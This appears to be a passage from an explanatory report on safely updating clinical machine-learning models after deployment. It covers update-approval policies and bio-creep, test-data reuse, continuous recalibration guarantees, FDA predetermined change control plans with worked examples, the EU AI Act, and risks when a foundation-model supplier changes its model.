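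| Compare with original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with latest | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Count policy | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Ratio policy | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

In the slow decline, each candidate was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered each measure by 0.0125. The policy that compared candidates with the latest version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. Each candidate really was within the margin of the version it replaced, so bad luck in testing doesn't explain the fall.

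In the simulation with ups and downs, candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. The original version was weak and nearly every candidate beat it, so the policy that compared candidates with the original approved about 42 updates. It finished at 0.749, which lost part of the earlier improvement. Comparing candidates with the latest version worked well here, which suggests that the safety of this method depends on which updates the developer proposes.

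Cautious policies delayed good updates. When the developer only kept adding training data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 0.95, but approving everything reached that level sooner. When the improvements were large, the count policy averaged 0.753, compared with 0.790 for approving everything.

These simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same, which cannot be assumed in continuous domain adaptation. In a further test, candidate updates were worse on average than the approved version but looked better at certain times. The count policy approved some of them, and its average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating. Feng, Emerson and Simon advise using their two policies only if the ranking of versions stays fairly constant. They also suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in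 between. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of approving updates while the data are changing.

### Testing on the same patients again

The count and ratio policies use data from new patients for every test. Labelled patient data is expensive, so a developer may prefer to reuse one test set. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each measured AUC by 0.01, independently of the others. The highest-scoring version will look nearly 0.02 better than it is. If the developer keeps building on the highest-scoring version, overfitting to the reused test set can grow, as it did in the FDA's simulations.

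In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit this by telling the developer only whether an update passed. The developer learns far less about the test patients from a yes or no than from an exact score, but can still adapt to it. The second update may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second updates, four possible third ones and 1,023 possible updates in total over ten rounds. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among all of them. With a total of 5%, each update would have to reach a significance level of about 0.00005, which would block many good ones.

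Their methods waste less of the permitted error because, when an update passes, its share goes to later tests. A developer who is confident that every update will pass can assign the whole 5% to the first test and carry it forward after each success, but has nothing left after a failure. Further methods account for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to make the same mistakes. In experiments, these methods kept the rate of bad approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier approaches. However, a hospital with a new scanner still needs new test cases.

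### A guarantee for continuous recalibration

Some systems update after every patient or small batch, which leaves no time to approve each update separately. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) instead prove a limit on how much such updating can worsen performance on average. Their method builds on ordinary recalibration, starting with a range of plausible values for the intercept and slope, centred on the initial calibration, and shifting this range slightly after each outcome. A narrower starting range keeps predictions closer to the original model's but slows adaptation.

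The guarantee concerns the average loss, where the loss for one patient is −ln(p) and p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 80% costs 0.22 if the patient has the disease and 1.61 if not. Apart from constant factors, the average loss cannot exceed that of the original model by more than:

(d ÷ T) × ln(1 + T ÷ d)

Here d is the number of adjustable values and T is the number of patients. With two adjustable values, an intercept and a slope, the expression is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.003 after 5,000. With 12 adjustable values, it is 0.090 after 500 patients, so the guarantee is of little use for a method that adjusts thousands of parameters.

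The proof makes no assumptions about how patients change or how good the original model is, but it requires true outcomes and a formula that can return to the original predictions. It covers only the average over the whole period and all patients, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, or for one group throughout the period. Protecting each group would require running the method separately for each.

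Feng and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one designed for a best adjustment that stays constant and one for a best adjustment that changes from time to time. They used 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020 to predict a diagnosis of COPD, a chronic lung disease. The table gives averages over the period for the simpler version. The calibration error is an index where zero is ideal.

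| | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Recalibrated continuously | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Regularly refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Original and refitted models combined | 0.924 | 0.429 |

Recalibration corrected much of the error as diagnoses of COPD became less common. The version that expects change reduced the error further, to 0.450, but the two versions performed similarly in most other tests, and the researchers consider the simpler one sufficient in most settings. Combining the original model with a refitted one added the benefit of refitting and kept the guarantee, because the method can shift weight back to the original if the refitted model fails.

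One simulation tested such a failure by suddenly refitting the second model on only the latest 30 patients. The combined predictions got worse at first and then recovered. When the test included repeated shifts, their average AUC was 0.704, compared with 0.688 for the original model alone. In another simulation, continuous recalibration reduced the calibration error from 1.371 to 0.655 in a group that made up 20% of the patients, and from 0.612 to 0.199 in the larger group. The smaller group therefore remained less well calibrated.

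### A frozen monitor that can undo updates

Zhu proposes a different safeguard for models that adapt to a clinician's corrections during a case. The system saves its current state before each update and changes only a small part of the model. A separate monitor then checks the result. If the monitor rejects the update, the system restores the saved state and either asks the clinician another question or hands over the case.

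The monitor has fixed parameters, and developers calibrate it on data that play no part in the adaptation. It also never learns from the correction that prompted the update. Otherwise, a mistaken correction could change the model and the monitor in the same direction, and the update would appear to be sound. Part of the check uses a protected set of reference cases. The penalty for lost performance is:

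penalty = λ × (current loss − initial loss − tolerance), or zero if this is negative

The comparison is always with the initial model, so small losses within the tolerance cannot build up over several corrections.

Zhu wants developers to report how often the system undoes an update. If it never does, every update may have been good, or the monitor may not work. A developer could find out which by testing the monitor on updates known to be harmful. A frozen monitor can also become outdated if doctors redefine a disease and nobody relabels the reference cases. Zhu has not tested the proposal.

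### Trials of a system that changes

None of these tests shows whether patients do better. That takes a clinical trial, which normally requires the model to stay the same throughout. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes letting the system change during the trial. The proposal is meant for systems based on large language models, which users can influence through instructions even if the parameters stay fixed. The treatment under study would include the model, its users, the interface and the method of updating. Researchers would monitor the system continuously and could compare its patients with a control group.

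In early-phase drug trials, researchers have used each patient's results to choose later treatment for more than 30 years. But those trials choose among defined treatments, whereas an AI update can create a treatment that did not exist when the trial began.

The main objection is that such a trial may not show which version worked. Suppose a hospital uses three versions in turn, each for 1,000 patients, and compares each with 1,000 controls. In each control group, 100 patients die. With the AI, 60 die under the first version, 75 under the second and 115 under the third. Overall, 250 patients die with the AI and 300 without it, a clear success, but the hospital is left with the version that had the worst results. The trial can't establish that this version is harmful either, because its 15 extra deaths could be due to chance.

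Rosenthal and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate the contributions of the system's parts, and argue that only the results of the whole system matter. This is a good argument when testing whether a particular way of updating helps patients, provided future updates resemble past ones. It is less convincing if the hospital replaces the underlying language model, a change they would allow.

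Recording the version used for each patent and keeping a control group throughout would at least make a comparison possible. Researchers often neglect to record the version even in ordinary studies. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of commercial products for eye images reported the model version. Rosenthal and colleagues also doubt that a changing system suits every use. They expect less benefit for predictable tasks such as diagnosis from images, and think the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robots.

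### How often to release

Frequent releases correct errors sooner. Suppose a fault causes ten missed findings a month, and the developer can repair it only at the next scheduled release. With a release every six months, the average wait is three months, during which 30 findings are missed. Monthly releases cut the average wait to half a month and the missed findings to five. Testing lengthens both waits, and a two-month silent run would remove much of the advantage of monthly releases.

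Each release also creates another chance to approve a bad update. Over five years, a monthly schedule requires 60 approvals and a yearly one requires five. Users also have to adjust to each release. If radiologists need two months to learn where a new version makes mistakes, a monthly schedule replaces it before they have learned. In work on continuous recalibration, larger and more frequent adjustments likewise usually reduce the harm from adapting too slowly but increase the risk of doing worse than the original model.

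Urgent repairs and gradual improvements need different update schedules. A hospital can deal with a dangerous fault immediately by returning to the old version or changing a threshold, and the manufacturer can save small improvements for a larger release that justifies a full silent run. Zhu similarly proposes that adjustments for one patient take effect at once and disappear when the case ends, while anything that could affect later patients waits for a periodic, audited update.

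## What regulators let a model change after approval

A manufacturer may not be free to release an update even if it passes every test. Medical device law developed around products that stay the same after sale. A regulator examines the evidence for one version of a device and allows the manufacturer to sell that version. If the manufacturer then makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, U.S. law generally requires a new application before the changed device goes on sale.

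Retraining can easily count as such a change because it may alter the model's answer for any patient. A locked model is therefore the simplest kind to bring to market. The evidence the regulator examined still applies to the version in use, whereas a continuously learning model replaces that version with its first update.

### The US change control plan

In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers the additional option of submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan states which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

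The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as the 2024 edition, which describes them in detail. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 edition also explains when a change still needs a new submission. Although the guidance is only advice, an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

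The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data, supporting another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The changes cannot alter the device's intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. The 2024 edition recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which helps prevent bio-creep. It also addresses whether errors in the reference labels are independent of the model's errors. They would not be if the labels came from reviewers who had accepted the model's mistakes.

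The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, since small losses from separate changes can add up.

Changes under a plan do not immediately lower the standard for other products. Many AI devices reach the U.S. market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use a changed version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

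### An imagined plan for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that outlines the heart's chambers on MRI scans from manufacturers A and B. It expects its customers to buy scanners from manufacturer C, so it includes this plan in its application:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the existing network to support C's scanners |
| What stays fixed | The chambers outlined, the type of MRI scan, the network's design and the restriction to adults |
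| Test cases | 200 patients for each manufacturer, from hospitals that supplied no training scans |
| Correct outlines | Two experts who do not see the model's outlines, and a third to settle disagreements |
| Pass mark for C | The 95% confidence interval for the average Dice score lies above 0.85 |
| Pass mark for A and B | The 95% confidence interval for the change in Dice score lies above −0.02, against both the original and the latest version |
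| If a test fails | Record the failure and do not release the update |
| Release | A numbered version, a new label, notice to hospitals and a way to restore the old version |

The retrained model has an average Dice score of 0.89 on C's scans (confidence interval 0.88 to 0.90). On A's scans, the score changes by −0.005 (−0.010 to 0.000). Both results pass. On B's scans, the score changes by −0.015 (−0.024 to −0.006). The company therefore cannot rule out a loss greater than 0.02 on B's scans, so the update fails, even though it would help every hospital with a scanner from C.

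The company would break its plan if it now relaxed the limit to −0.03. It can repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the planned change, such as corrupt test files. It could also train another candidate, though testing more candidates on the same patients' data would make it more likely that one passes by luck.

Outlining scar tissue or reading children's scans would need a new submission, because the plan covers neither. In a similar hypothetical example from the FDA, the maker of software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays can add new X-ray machines under its plan, but it cannot add the detection of collapsed lungs, even if the software is just as accurate at that. In another example, a company makes a change that its plan lists but has to submit a new application because it tested the change against a different reference standard from the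 one in the protocol.

The guidance also notes that an updated model may give a patient a different answer than before. It suggests that manufacturers consider whether to run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell users about any clinically important differences.

### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes without a person reviewing them. It calls this "continuous learning", although such a system might still produce numbered versions. Because automatic changes add complexity, the FDA's 2024 guidance advises manufacturers to set limits on them and to discuss the plan with the agency before applying.

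Recalibration shows how such a limit could work. A plan might let software adjust the intercept of a risk model automatically, but by no more than 0.5 in either direction. A predicted risk of 10% could then move only to between 6.3% and 15.5%. Any larger correction would have to wait for a person to investigate. A comparable limit would be much harder to set for a neural network with millions of parameters, because a small change in the parameters can greatly change the output for some images.

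A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to state which local conditions justify a change, and the label at each hospital should describe the version in use there. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies.

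Local versions would solve the heart software's problem if the plan allowed them. The company could release the new version for C's scanners and keep the old one for A and B. But each local version needs its own evidence. If 50 hospitals each had their own version, and each needed 200 local test patients, the company would have to find 10,000 patients with expert outlines, and small hospitals might never have enough.

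### A cleared plan for radiotherapy software

FDA (2026) cleared GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy, on 27 March 2026, and GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance on 4 June. The company will tell customers when an update is available and send them release notes, so that they can decide whether to install it. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported on 29 August that GE HealthCare could deploy updates automatically, but the FDA's summary does not describe automatic updates.

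The plan permits five kinds of change. The company can add new models for CT or MRI, and new models for cone-beam CT scans from three types of Elekta radiotherapy machine. It can also apply its existing CT models to those cone-beam scans, retrain models on better data, and retrain them with a network design the FDA has already cleared. This is broader than domain adaptation, since new models can outline additional body parts if the plan lists them.

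Each structure has to pass two of three tests. The first requires a Dice score of at least 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 for new structures, depending on their size. The second requires the average distance between the model's outline and the correct one to be below 3 millimetres. The third requires users to give the outlines an average rating of at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. For a retrained model, the Dice and distance tests also require a result no worse than the latest release's, within a statistical margin that the public summary does not give.

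Under the two-out-of-three rule, an outline can pass despite a weak result on one measure. The FDA cleared the software's outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, although users rated it only 2.6 on average, on a scale where 2 means major edits are needed and 3 means minor ones. The outline passed because its Dice score and distance were acceptable. Under the plan, a retrained outline could similarly fail the Dice test and still reach hospitals.

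The plan also compares retrained models only with the latest release, whereas the FDA's guidance recommends comparing them with the original as well. The minimum scores limit how far an outline's quality could decline over several releases, and other checks provide some protection. The company has to analyse results by subgroup, such as age and scanner type, and show that each model as a whole does not need substantially more editing. Clinicians have to review the outlines and can correct them before treatment.

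The evidence for a new model can still be narrow. The two models in the March clearance were tested on 189 scans from seven U.S. institutions, and all the brain scans came from one of those institutions. A hospital with different scanners has good reason to test an update on its own patients before installing it.

### Planned changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats planned changes similarly. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

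Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A manufacturer could therefore plan to adapt a model to a new scanner, much as in the United States. However, the AI Act does not replace device law, which may still require a review of the planned change.

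Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. These powers protect individual patients, but they do not give clinicians a say in whether the manufacturer retrains the model or which labels it uses.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. The Act's introductory text describes such systems as adapting automatically, so a company that retrains its model by hand once a year may fall outside this duty. Article 10 would still require the company to examine its training data for bias, especially data that the system's own outputs have influenced,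 such as labels in which reviewers accepted the model's mistakes.

These duties do not yet apply to medical device makers, which have a longer transition period than most other providers of high-risk AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that most of the Act's high-risk requirements should not apply directly to medical devices, and that device law should address AI instead.

Lee and colleagues see accountability as the main strength of the EU approach, because the required records let an investigator reconstruct how a model changed. They write that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a manufacturer may be strictly liable if inadequate documentation prevents a court from establishing how a failure occurred. But preparing and assessing this documentation can delay updates that a model needs to remain accurate.

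South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act combines the US approach of planned changes with the EU approach of detailed records. Korean regulators also judge software by what it does rather than how its maker labels it. In 2020, for example, they approved a Samsung blood pressure app as a medical device without treating the whole phone platform as one. Lee and colleagues point out that an update could turn a wellness app into a medical device if the app begins to guide diagnosis or treatment.

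### When a supplier changes the underlying model

Change control plans assume that the device manufacturer decides when the model changes. This may not be true of a device built on another company's foundation model. The supplier might replace the model overnight with a faster or cheaper one, and the device could start giving different advice even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026. These devices can accept open-ended questions and may give different answers to similar ones. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change what the FDA expects from manufacturers (National Law Review, 2026). The agency asked for comments by 19 October.

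Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach modelled on how clinicians are trained. A device would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and then be shown to work under real or realistic clinical conditions. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat these tests and compare the results with the originals. A change control plan might allow some changes without a new submission. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

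Regulators could set stricter requirements for devices that act more independently or whose errors could do more harm. For example, an update to a device that only supplies information might need less evidence than the same update to one that acts without a clinician's supervision.

Repeated testing could reveal an unannounced change by a supplier. Suppose a manufacturer runs 500 stored cases through its device every night, and about ten recommendations normally differ from the previous night because the model's answers vary. If 60 differ one night, the supplier has probably changed something. But patients may already have received advice from the changed model by the time the manufacturer notices.

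The manufacturer could protect itself earlier with a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version of the model available and give notice before replacing it. If the supplier later withdraws that version, the manufacturer can't go back to it unless it runs its own copy, with the supplier's permission.

The FDA's paper also considers a voluntary file in which a supplier could give the agency confidential information about its model. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing that information, and the FDA would not be authorising the model itself. The file could help with the initial review, but it would do less to control later changes unless the supplier kept it up to date. A supplier that mainly serves other industries may see little reason to take part.

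### Too restrictive or too permissive?

The main argument that prior authorisation is too restrictive is that patients can be harmed while an improvement waits for approval. Earlier versions of the contouring software had no change control plan, and the FDA took 220 days to clear one in 2020 (510k Database, *K193252 Contour ProtegeAI*) and 231 days to clear another in 2021 (510k Database, *K210632 Contour ProtegeAI*). At ten missed findings a month, the fault imagined earlier would cause about 72 during a 220-day wait.

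Some reviews are faster. The FDA cleared another version of the contouring software in February 2025 after 27 days, and a delay of that length would mean about nine missed findings at the same rate. A hospital can also switch off a faulty model or change its threshold during the review.

A more serious limitation is that a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Lee and colleagues argue that the U.S. system offers less structure for unplanned drift, which they consider especially likely to cause harm. A manufacturer might plan for new makes of scanner but not for a software upgrade to old ones, such as the upgrade that disrupted breast screening in Grampian. Adding the missing change to the plan generally requires a new submission. A broader plan would avoid this, but the FDA would then have to approve changes the manufacturer could describe only vaguely.

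The opposite objection is that plans leave too much to the manufacturer, which collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, despite having a commercial interest in the result. The FDA reviews the methods beforehand but does not normally check each result before release. It does not intend to re-examine whether earlier updates under the plan were adequate, even when the manufacturer later applies for another change. The penalties for breaking a plan are severe, but they deter misconduct only if somebody is likely to discover it.

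This objection is strongest when the plan has weak tests. A company could follow a two-out-of-three rule and still release an outline that is worse on one measure. Stricter pass marks would reduce this risk without requiring a new application for every update, but they would also block some useful updates. Publishing each update's results by scanner and patient group would let hospitals look for losses that matter to them. The FDA already recommends that labels describe the changes and the device's current performance. However, manufacturers can withhold trade secrets, and a summary may leave out the scanner a particular hospital uses.
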